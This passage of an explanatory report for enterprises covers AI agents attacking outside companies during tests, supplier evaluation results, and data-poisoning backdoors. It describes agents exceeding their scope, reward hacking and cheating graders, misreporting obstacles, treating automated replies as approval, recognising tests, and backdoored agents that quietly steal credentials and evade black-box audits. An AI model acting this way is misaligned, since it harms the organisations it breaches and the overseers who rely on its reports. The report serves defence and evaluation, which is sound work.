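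The operators got the model to cooperate partly by telling it it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic's own test prompts also unintentionally gave the models a false account of where they were. In both cases, a model attacked real companies after being given a description that made the attack look legitimate.

The cases differ more in what the victim should expect afterwards. A spy can use stolen data and has a reason to come back after the victim closes the first way in. An agent on a test run has no goal beyond its task, and the attack may stop because the run reaches its limit. But no operator is there at the decision points to judge that a target is too sensitive or the wrong one.

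A defender can seldom tell during an attack which kind it faces. Hugging Face couldn't, even after it had established that an agent system was responsible. It makes sense to contain both kinds in the same way and determine who was behind the attack later.

### What six in 141,006 can and cannot tell

Anthropic's July count gives a rate of about 4.3 breaches per 100,000 runs. If each run carried that risk independently of the others, the chance of at least one breach in *n* runs would be

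1 − (1 − 6/141,006)ⁿ

For 50,000 runs, this is about 88%. Irregular usually runs at least thousands of simulations before a model release, so a large laboratory could plausibly reach 50,000. Irregular reports fewer than one incident in 10,000 advanced simulations, which is compatible with Anthropic's figure.

But the runs were not independent. Four of the six hit the same organisation because they shared a scenario, including its unlucky name and open connection. Counting the three incidents instead of the six runs lowers the chance to about 65%.

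Even that figure assumes that breaches are spread evenly over the runs. Suppose, for illustration, that one scenario in ten has a fault of this kind, that the other nine never produce a breach, and that the average rate is still 4.3 per 100,000. A tester who runs one randomly chosen scenario 50,000 times then has only about a 10% chance of seeing any breach, but should expect about 21 if that scenario is faulty.

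The number of runs is a poor measure of the danger. The number of different set-ups and whether anyone has checked each one matter more, because 10,000 safe runs of one scenario provide very little evidence about the safety of a new one.

The count is also uncertain. Anthropic's first search missed an incident, and the fourth came from transcripts outside the original review, so dividing seven by 141,006 would not give a corrected rate. AISI's rate was 10 in 122, or about 8%, roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's, but AISI counted unsuccessful attempts and its agents had internet access by design. No single figure describes the risk that an agent under test will attack someone.

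The 88% is the chance that a tester's agents breach at least one outside organisation, not any particular one. A given company's risk depends a good deal on what it has left exposed.

### How a company becomes a target

An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine argues that an agent may pick a company for a single credential, dataset or trusted route to something else. Companies, however, often judge their appeal to attackers by what their data would be worth to a thief or a foreign government.

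The 2026 cases support this. The Medicare portal held statistics that an agent needed for a research question. Agents reached the Census data and a health reporting system in Victoria with access keys that someone had left exposed. The security company had a scanner that trusted packages from PyPI. The company attacked because of its name had none of the data the agents were looking for, which existed only in the simulation.

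Ben Bernstein, an adviser to the security company Huntress, argues in SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* that a company has a basic IT hygiene problem if a model can get in by accident, because people, scripts and stray models all take the easiest route. The weak passwords and open debug pages in Anthropic's account support his argument. It fits the AISI case less well, because the agent there invented people to deceive a maintainer.

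It also leaves open where the path leads. An agent's easiest route depends on its task, which the company in its way can't know. A small firm with dull data and good links to others may be more useful to an agent than a bank. Any of the following can make an enterprise a useful stepping stone:

- credentials that also open cloud accounts or customers' systems
- source code, build systems or publishing accounts for software that others install
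- computing power or storage that a stranger can use
- automated systems that install, open or run material from outside
- connections that customers or suppliers accept without a further check
- reference data, benchmark material or statistics that answer a question agents often get
- pages that anyone can edit

Fortune (2026) describes a German wiki where researchers attributed more than 15,000 edits to AI agents. The agents used its pages to exchange tips on cheating and hacking. The site was useful to them because anyone could edit it.

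For threat modelling, the Infosecurity Magazine piece recommends assessing an unspecified outside agent by what it could reach, what privileges it would gain, which trusted connections it could use and what it could do next. Existing models are most likely to omit the last of these. For example, a test server may score low on every measure of business value and still hold a key to a customer's cloud account.

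### Exposures to remove first

Few companies can fix everything on that list soon, so the exposures are ranked below mainly by how little skill an agent needs to exploit them, and partly by how quickly a company can remove them.

| Exposure | What happened in 2026 | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Working credentials on public sites | Agents used keys they found online for US Census data and a Victorian health system | Revoke them, then find out who published them |
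| Internal pages open to the internet, and weak passwords | Anthropic's models got into companies through both | Take the pages offline or require a proper login |
| Old public systems | An agent got into Medicare's statistics portal | Move the data to a maintained system and shut the old one down |
| Automated systems that run outside material | A malware scanner exposed its owner's credentials | Remove every credential that the system can do without |
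| Outside code contributions | An agent used false identities to press for approval | Require a review that no number of friendly comments can replace |

Exposed credentials come first because an agent that finds one doesn't need to discover a flaw. Deleting the page where a key appeared is not enough, because copies may exist elsewhere and the key works until someone revokes it.

Old public systems are slower to deal with, and they are easy to neglect because the information on them is harmless. The Australian minister responsible for the Medicare portal asked for its data to be moved to the government's current open-data site, which is better protected. A well-kept public source might also make an agent less likely to look for another way in. That probably helps only somewhat, because the Census data was already public and agents still fetched it with somebody else's credentials.

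## What a supplier's test results can show

A company that buys an agent usually sees the supplier's test results before it has any of its own. Many of these results come from a system card, a report that a lab publishes with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, released in September 2026, with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July intrusion.

In one test, OpenAI added a second flag to the hardest ExploitGym tasks, in a nearby service that the models had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that service in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did.

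AISI ran a different test and got the opposite ranking. It simulated a hacking exercise with internet access and checked for supply-chain attacks, which insert malicious code into software that others install. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

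Both tests ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, and both results may be correct. One test involved a service planted next to the task, and the other involved open-source projects on a simulated internet. A buyer who read only one of them would have formed a firm and possibly wrong opinion about which model keeps to its task. An evaluation is evidence about one model in one harness, with particular safeguards, tasks and scoring. The more of these the buyer's deployment shares, the more the result applies to it.

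### Cheating the scorer

METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in a skilled person's working time) that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got three very different answers, depending on how it counted cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
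| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR regards none of these measurements as robust. Sol cheated by reward hacking. For example, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to see the tests it would face, and in another task it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

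METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks affect how much a model cheats, so a buyer who gives different instructions may see more or less cheating. An enterprise is exposed to the same problem if it scores its invoice agent by the number of invoices closed and the agent can close an invoice without checking it.

METR did this work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published text. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on confidential information, and METR asks readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

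### Faulty tasks

Some ExploitGym tasks had no permitted solution, and well-known benchmarks have faults too. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training, and it concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Flawed tests lower scores and familiar problems raise them, so a buyer can't simply correct for the error.

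A fault can also make a test too easy. In December 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a simulated, hardened company network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. A misconfigured router let the agents reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network had no security staff to respond, and some Windows protections were off. The result is still a serious warning about these models' abilities, but it doesn't show that they could take over a well-defended company's network.

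Suppliers sometimes correct test results after publishing them. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health tests 19 days after the system card came out, because it had misconfigured the tests. Anyone who copies a figure from a system card into a risk assessment should record the date and check the card's change log before relying on the figure.

### Agents that recognise a test

AISI uses the term "evaluation awareness" for when a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour as a result. Testers mostly look for it in the model's written reasoning, where they can count remarks about being tested but can't easily establish how the thought of being tested affected the model's behaviour.

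Newer models more often show signs of knowing that they are being tested. OpenAI replayed 54,218 real tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, with simulated tool responses. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, and Sol's in 2.8%. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found such awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. During Astra's training, OpenAI also measured a slight rise in reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored, though the size of the rise varied between datasets. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed still more signs of evaluation awareness, according to the passages from its system card in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

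A model may therefore behave well in a test partly because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI checked for this in the Codex replay, where Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol 73, a drop of 53%. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned being tested, the drop was about 57%, so stated awareness of testing doesn't seem to explain the improvement. The check can't rule out unstated awareness, though, and OpenAI reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning contains. Apollo concluded that, given so much awareness of testing and only three days to run its tests, the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way.

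Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be a simulation, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in it. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly identified a fake target, the 29.2% figure overstates the danger to real ones. AISI had not determined whether this was the case when OpenAI published the card. But the models in Anthropic's incidents had dismissed evidence that their targets were real, so a model's belief that its target is simulated is weak evidence that real targets are safe.

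Testers are trying to make their simulations more convincing. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a set-up whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably tell from real use. That was in April, before Astra, and each new generation of models will need the same check.

### A different model, harness or set of safeguards

OpenAI reports that attacks on infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold under its production harness and system prompt, compared with the lightweight, generic prompts it uses to test research models. It calls the experiments preliminary, and it attributes the drop to the ChatGPT harness in one passage of its report and to the Codex harness in another. No outside tester is known to have confirmed the figure.

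OpenAI has published more detail on a single instruction, its confirmation policy, which tells an agent when to stop and get the user's approval. OpenAI placed models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous requests and confusing permissions, where every task could still be done safely. These are shares of deliberately difficult tasks, so they don't predict failure rates in ordinary work:

| Unwanted outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
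|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy helped Sol a lot and Astra a little, but it didn't help Astra with data leaks. OpenAI's users get the policy by default. An enterprise that writes its own harness should check whether its agent gets the policy too, particularly if the agent can make payments.

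The description of the task matters just as much. According to the system card, AISI's supply-chain test produced attacks in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. (The first figure, 12%, doesn't match the 29.2% that AISI published later. The two may come from different versions of the test or count different acts, so they shouldn't be combined.) In AISI's real incident in July, nobody had told the agents how they could and could not use the internet, and OpenAI says AISI considers this a possible cause. A clear sentence about scope takes little effort to write and is apparently very effective, but it did not prevent every attack in the test.

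The model itself also changes. GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months after GPT-6 Astra, scored much the same on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI also adjusted how readily the model refuses high-risk requests, after finding that it had become easier to talk out of its safeguards. An upgrade that makes an agent better at spreadsheets can also make its reports less trustworthy, so a test record needs to include the exact version as well as the product name.

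### The rule of three

Suppose a supplier reports that its agent completed 300 test tasks without a failure. If the agent fails each task with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

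*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, if an agent completes *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. For 300 clean trials the bound is 1%, so the agent could still fail 1,000 times in 100,000 tasks. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but 300 trials are too few to show that. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean trials. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

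Apollo's work on Astra shows what a small test can miss. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. If that is the true rate, a tester who stopped at 300 runs would have seen no falsified labels about 60% of the time. Apollo then did 20,000 more runs with prompts that explained the harm inaccurate data would do, and found no false labels. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate for those prompts is 0.015%, but that bound doesn't apply to prompts without the explanation.

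The rule also assumes that the test tasks resemble the real work and that the tester catches every failure. If the tester catches only half, the bound doubles, and 300 clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of 2%. The assumption that trials are independent is also weak. OpenAI's planted-flag test used only two planted services, and OpenAI concedes that Astra's clean record there is limited evidence about other tasks. A tester also can't fix the agent after each failure, rerun the same tasks and count the last clean batch, because the agent has by then been fitted to those tasks.

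An agent's failure rate doesn't stay constant under attack, because attackers can try again and learn from each attempt. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts at prompt injection through outside content. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, used a different set of attacks and estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts against Astra would succeed, down from 27.0% for Sol. The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable, but a buyer whose agent reads email from strangers should ask for the chance that an attack succeeds over repeated attempts.

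### Why supplier tests are still worth having

Few buyers could replay 54,218 coding tasks or read a model's raw reasoning, and specialists with early access find problems that a customer's pilot would miss. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but when it combined them with a hijack of the agent, the attack worked about half the time (OpenAI, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025).

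Test results can also lead a supplier to hold back a product. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to concern that existing safeguards may not be enough for later models. A test result that leads a supplier to shelve a launch is more credible than a good score published alongside one.

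METR found the visible misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and shared it, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR could become more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to hide it. A buyer should therefore treat a system card that reports specific failures as better evidence than one that reports none, and ask what the supplier did about each failure. The contract determines whether the buyer can see the underlying evidence.

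### Tests to repeat before deployment

The buyer's own acceptance tests should use the exact model version, harness, instructions, tools and permissions that the agent will have at work. Published results suggest where to look first:

| Situation to stage | The agent passes if it | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| A system denies access | Stops or asks for help | Sol looked for a way round in 64% of runs, Astra in 19% |
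| A tool it needs is down | Reports that it could not do the work | Sol failed to admit this ten times as often as Astra |
| An automatic reply answers its request for approval | Keeps waiting | Astra sometimes went ahead in AISI's test |
| An unapproved purchase would help the task | Passes the decision to a person | With the policy, 7.4% of Sol's runs and 4.3% of Astra's included an unauthorised transaction |
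| A document contains planted instructions | Ignores them | 15 attempts gave an 8.5% chance of success against Astra |
| A credential for another system is within reach | Leaves it alone | OpenAI flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials |

The third test is easy to overlook. Astra often asked for permission in AISI's simulation, but it sometimes treated an automated reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Many corporate mailboxes send these replies when someone is on holiday.

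For each situation, the tester should run several hundred varied tasks and check the state of the systems afterwards, because the agent's own report may be wrong. If the business can't tolerate a failure rate of 1%, 300 runs without a failure won't be enough. For the most damaging actions, no affordable number of runs will be enough, so those actions need a limit outside the agent. The tester should repeat the tests after any change to the model, harness, instructions or permissions.

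These tests are designed to elicit misbehaviour from an agent, so they need their own isolation. For tests of dangerous capabilities, the research firm Forrester recommends independent checks of containment, limits on outbound network traffic, criteria for stopping the run, a named owner for incidents, a procedure for notifying outsiders and retention of the evidence. A pilot of an invoice agent can use lighter safeguards, but someone still has to watch it and be able to stop it.

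The safest arrangement replaces every system the agent could harm with a stand-in. In AISI's supply-chain test, other AI models wrote all the tool responses, and the agent couldn't reach a real network. An enterprise can similarly use a stand-in payment system that records orders but pays nobody. Test credentials should not work in production, and the test should not share a package mirror or any other service with production. Invented companies should have domain names ending in .test, which nobody can register, so that the agent can't find a real company behind the name. Before the first run, an engineer should try every route out of the test environment, including routes through shared services.

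Simulated systems make it easier for the agent to notice that it is being tested. Realistic records and the production instructions make this less likely but don't rule it out. After the simulation, the agent can start real work with read-only access or with a person approving each action, while the tester compares its behaviour with the test record. If the agent asks for approval less often or tries more denied actions than it did in the tests, the earlier results no longer justify giving it more access.

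## Risks that enter during training

Acceptance tests of a finished agent can miss a fault from training because the fault may appear only under conditions that the tester never stages. Somebody may have planted training data or altered the files after training, or a badly built task may have rewarded the wrong behaviour. An enterprise that fine-tunes a model on its own tickets or logs takes on all of these risks.

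### 250 documents

Data poisoning means planting examples in training data so that a model learns something its developer did not intend. One possible result is a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a trigger appears in its input, when it does what the attacker chose. Much of the text that suppliers use for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, comes from the public web, where anyone can publish.

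Researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute tested how much planted text an attacker would need to poison a model (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document taught the model to produce gibberish after the trigger `<SUDO>`. They chose gibberish because they could measure it clearly and without further training.

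The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the models still wrote normally when the trigger was absent.

Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. If *N* documents of average length *t* go into a training set of *D* tokens (word fragments), the poisoned share is

*N* × *t* / *D*

The experiment found that training on more data did not protect larger models. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. If the attack had required poisoning 0.1% of the training data, the attacker would have needed about 7,000 documents for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest.

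Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

Extra clean data does make the poison harder to find. Suppose a reviewer reads *s* randomly chosen examples from a set of *M*, of which *k* are poisoned. The chance of missing all the poison is about

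(1 − *k*/*M*)ˢ

If 250 of 100,000 training examples are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 500 at random has a 29% chance of seeing none of them. If the same 250 are among a million examples, the chance rises to 88%, although the poison may work just as well.

### From gibberish to actions

Souly and colleagues did not show that such a backdoor survives post-training, the later training stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant or agent. They also left open whether a backdoor that triggers harmful actions requires more poisoned data than one that triggers gibberish.

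A follow-up from a partly overlapping team addressed both points. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that issues computer commands. The planted behaviour was a command to download and run an attacker's code. One trigger was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name, so the victim's own request could set off the behaviour.

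The backdoor survived in the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters. When given the file-path trigger, the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. The figure was 51.9% for a model less than half that size and 13.1% for the smallest. Poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on capability tests.

The 92.7% result required poisoning 0.1% of the training text, or about 500,000 documents. That is 2,000 times the 250 used in the gibberish experiment, so the smaller number is not a sound estimate of how many documents it takes to hijack an agent. With 2,500 documents and a different trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model still issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, but this was a single training run. Poisoning half a million documents may also be more feasible than it sounds. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could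 alter enough of Wikipedia to poison about 0.27% of a widely used training set.

Commercial models are much larger than 4 billion parameters, and the trend with size may or may not continue at that scale. Their suppliers may also filter training data better than a research team does.

Fine-tuning takes far fewer examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents that worked normally until the system date reached a chosen year. After that, the agents still did the legitimate work but also sent out the user's credentials, and their replies mentioned only the work. *PoisonForge* (2026) describes a subtler attack that plants a bias in only one type of task.

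| Planted behaviour | Stage | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Pretraining | 250 | Worked at every size up to 13 billion parameters |
| Command that runs an attacker's code | Pretraining, then clean post-training | About 500,000 | 92.7% of prompts, in at least one of 32 attempts |
| Hidden theft of credentials | Fine-tuning | About 1,000 | Often worked; never below 750 |
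| Bias in one type of task | Fine-tuning | 10 | Worked 38.8% of the time on average across 12 models |

The experiments used different models and measures, so the rows give only a rough idea of scale. But they suggest that the amount of poison needed depends heavily on the behaviour and the training stage, and that no single number is a safe threshold.

### Looking for a hidden trigger

The term "sleeper agent" for a backdoored model comes from a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. According to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), they trained models that behaved helpfully during evaluation but turned harmful when, for example, the prompt gave a different year. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Because the researchers had inserted it deliberately, the 2024 paper provides evidence about how long backdoors last but little about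 how often they occur.

Detection has since improved with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, describes probes that detected sleeper-agent behaviour even though their training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. A defender can therefore notice that a model is about to misbehave without knowing the trigger. But the published results come from models that researchers had backdoored themselves, and attackers may build their backdoors differently.

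Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that searches for the trigger itself, using three signs of a backdoor. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples and leak fragments of them, they often respond to an approximate version of the trigger, and when the trigger appears, they focus on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed output, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is too few models to show that false alarms are rare, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 21% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Microsoft says the scanner works less well when the trigger leads to varied output, such as insecure code, which is closer to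 what an attacker would want from a coding agent.

Both methods need the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A customer who reaches a model only over the network can't use either method and has to ask whether the supplier has. Questioning the finished model from outside is much less effective. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), five such techniques detected a narrow backdoor at most 3.3% of the time. Having another AI model read the training data worked better. Of the examples it rated most suspicious, five of seven were poisoned when poison made up 12.5% of the data, and one of three when it made up about 3%.

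The most practical check for a buyer is to monitor the agent's actions. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that examines each tool call before it runs. In their tests, it caught every instance of credential theft and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls. However, they tested only one malicious command, so how well it detects other attacks is unknown.

### Shortcuts that training rewards

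A model can also learn harmful habits without an attacker. During reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks for reward. The grader that scores its attempts usually checks the result and may not be able to detect how the model got it.

Suppose an agent tries a shortcut in a fraction *a* of its attempts. The shortcut succeeds with probability *q* and the intended method with probability *p*. If the grader rewards both equally, the share of rewarded attempts that used the shortcut is

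*aq* / (*aq* + (1 − *a*)*p*)

If the intended method and the shortcut each succeed half the time, and the agent tries the shortcut in 1% of attempts, 1% of the rewarded attempts are shortcuts. If a missing tool makes the intended method impossible, 100% of the rewarded attempts are shortcuts, however rarely the agent tries them. When a task is broken in this way and the grader accepts the shortcut, training can therefore reinforce only the shortcut.

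When OpenAI reviewed the training of the model behind most of the July 2026 intrusion, it found a case in which an agent was rewarded after probing outside its task. The agent had to publish a post that showed a specified time, but its interface had no way to set the time. It explored its surroundings, found that its browser ran with full administrative rights, and used them to change the time. The review also found that this kind of probing increased over the course of a training run.

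The leaks in OpenAI's training environment had a similar effect. While the model was still in training, agents could use the package mirror to leave each other messages and reach the internet. Agents running on the model later found new ways to do both. OpenAI also found that the more serious unauthorised messages between agents, such as those that shared data, rose sharply during training. It believes agents developed the habit through legitimate practice with a collaboration tool, where exchanging information with other agents had helped them.

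OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the published evidence for it is limited. The charts cover one training run, and the data on probing cover only part of that run. A model also becomes more capable during training, so some of the increase could come from better skills rather than a stronger tendency to probe. Separating the two would require repeating the training with the faulty tasks repaired.

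Controlled experiments suggest that a model that learns to cheat on training tasks can also start to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, but it also misbehaved in ways the tasks had not rewarded, including attempts at sabotage when it worked as a coding agent. Safety training on chat-style prompts improved its behaviour in chat-style tests, but some of the misbehaviour persisted in agentic work. When the researchers presented cheating as acceptable during training, the model still cheated but did not develop the wider misbehaviour. Because the researchers supplied the cheating methods, the experiment shows that the effect is possible but not how often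 it occurs in ordinary training.

A habit of this kind is most likely to appear in deployment when something is broken, for example when an export fails or the agent lacks a permission. A buyer can't see the training tasks, so the staged outage and the denied request described in the previous section are the best available tests. A buyer can also ask the supplier how it finds faulty training tasks and what it does with a model that has already learned from them. OpenAI says it is adding reward models that penalise unsafe behaviour and setting thresholds for intervening in a training run. It has not yet published results showing how well these measures work.

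Suppliers can't penalise every shortcut. OpenAI notes that people often want an agent to find a quicker way, which makes it hard to decide which shortcuts to penalise during training.

### Altered files

A model reaches its user as a set of files, which somebody can tamper with after training. Microsoft distinguishes between tampering with the code and tampering with the weights. Some model files can contain code that runs as soon as someone loads them, so the damage may happen on a data scientist's laptop before any test begins. Malware scanning and file formats that hold only numbers help, and staff should open unfamiliar models on an isolated machine without credentials.

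A malware scanner won't detect altered weights because they contain no malicious code. It also won't detect a poisoned adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes how a base model behaves. Pallakonda and colleagues used adapters to install their backdoor. Anyone can upload adapters to a public repository, and users often choose them by their benchmark scores. Someone could also swap a dataset after a reviewer approves it but before training starts.

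Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* reports Cisco's finding that many repositories offer little cryptographic assurance of a model's origin or history. Companies also compress models, merge them and convert them to other formats, which makes tampering harder to trace. Subtle tampering can survive all of these changes.

### What a signature proves

A cryptographic signature lets a buyer check that files have not changed since a known party released them. The process has four steps:

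1. The publisher runs each file through a hash function, which turns it into a short digest. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different digest.
2. The publisher lists the digests and signs the list with a private key that nobody else should have.
3. The buyer obtains the matching public key through a channel it trusts and uses it to check the signature on the list.
4. The buyer computes the digests of the files it received and compares them with the list.

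If everything matches, the holder of the private key signed exactly these files. This protects against substitution in transit. For example, a workload that checked the digest should have rejected the container image that an agent stored under a trusted name in OpenAI's package mirror in July.

A signature doesn't establish that a model is safe. *SilentCall* assumes that the attacker is the publisher, who could sign the backdoored model so that every check would succeed. A supplier that unknowingly trained on poisoned text would also sign the result. Whoever steals the private key can sign anything, so the key should be kept where neither a training job nor an agent can reach it. Every conversion changes the digests, so a company that compresses a signed model has to check the original first and then sign its own version.

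A bill of materials lists what went into a product. For a model, it should include the base model, adapters, datasets and software, with versions and digests. It is most useful after something goes wrong. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, a company with complete lists needs only minutes to find every model that used it. However, the list is only a claim by whoever wrote it. A signature proves who made the claim but doesn't reveal omissions.

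| Question | Signature on the model | Bill of materials |
|---|---|---|
| Are these the files that the publisher released? | Yes, if the key is safe | Only if it is signed and lists digests |
| What went into the model? | Gives no answer | Yes, as far as the publisher knows and discloses |
| Was the training data free of poison? | Gives no answer | Gives no answer, but shows where to look |
| Does a hosted service run this version? | Gives no answer | Gives no answer |

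The last row matters to most enterprises because they use hosted models and never receive the files. They depend on the provider's assurances and on repeating their own tests when the model's behaviour changes.

### Fine-tuning on a company's own tickets

A software company might fine-tune a support agent on 100,000 closed tickets. Anthropic argues that the main obstacle to poisoning a model is getting text into its training data at all. A support queue largely removes that obstacle, because customers and strangers write to it every day.

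The company should therefore record who wrote each example, when, through which channel and who changed it later. This record, called data provenance, lets the company remove everything from a source that turns out to be hostile. Limiting how many examples each account can contribute also helps, because an attack's success depends heavily on the number of poisoned examples. At five per account, an attacker would need 200 accounts to place 1,000 examples but only two to place ten, so the limit is useful against hidden tool calls but weak against a subtle bias.

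If the company trains the model to reproduce only the replies to tickets, an outsider who files tickets can plant a trigger but can't choose the model's response. Write access to the replies therefore matters more than the ability to file tickets. Few people should have that access, and nobody should be able to edit a closed ticket without leaving a record. The company should also remove passwords and personal data before training, because models memorise some of their training data.

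Companies should take particular care when they train an agent on its own past work. If the agent closes a ticket by switching off a failing check and the log records a success, training the next version on that log rewards the shortcut, just as OpenAI's faulty tasks did. Companies should label work by agents and add it to the training set only after someone has confirmed that the agent solved the problem by permitted means. A ticket that the customer reopens within a week is a bad training example, even if the agent closed it quickly.

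After training, the company needs behavioural tests that were kept out of the training data and written by someone who did not assemble it. General benchmarks are not enough, because the poisoned models in *PoisonForge* stayed within one percentage point of the originals on standard tests. A better test is to give the fine-tuned model and its base the same requests, then repeat them with a different date, customer or file path. The testers should compare the tool calls as well as the replies, because the replies in *SilentCall* never mentioned the theft. No set of variations can cover every possible trigger, but an unexplained tool call is a good reason to stop the release.

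A company has to repeat these tests after every round of fine-tuning, even if the base model passed. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning itself activates a backdoor. A company that trains its own model knows the training recipe, so, unlike ordinary users of open models, it can train a second copy on a smaller set of examples from trusted staff and compare the two. Pallakonda and colleagues found that this kind of comparison exposed their backdoor.

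A signed release path makes sure that the model in production is the one that passed:

1. The data team freezes the dataset and records its digest and sources.
2. The training job reads the frozen copy and has no right to change it or to release a model.
3. A separate system tests the resulting files and records their digests with the results.
4. Someone outside the training team approves the release, and a signing service signs those digests.
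5. Production refuses any model or adapter without a valid signature, or with a version number that the company has withdrawn.

For a small company, a shared drive with strict permissions and a second person's approval would cover much of this. If the company only wants the agent to know its procedures, it may not need to fine-tune a model, because the agent can look them up. This avoids the training risks, but the text the agent reads could still contain planted instructions.

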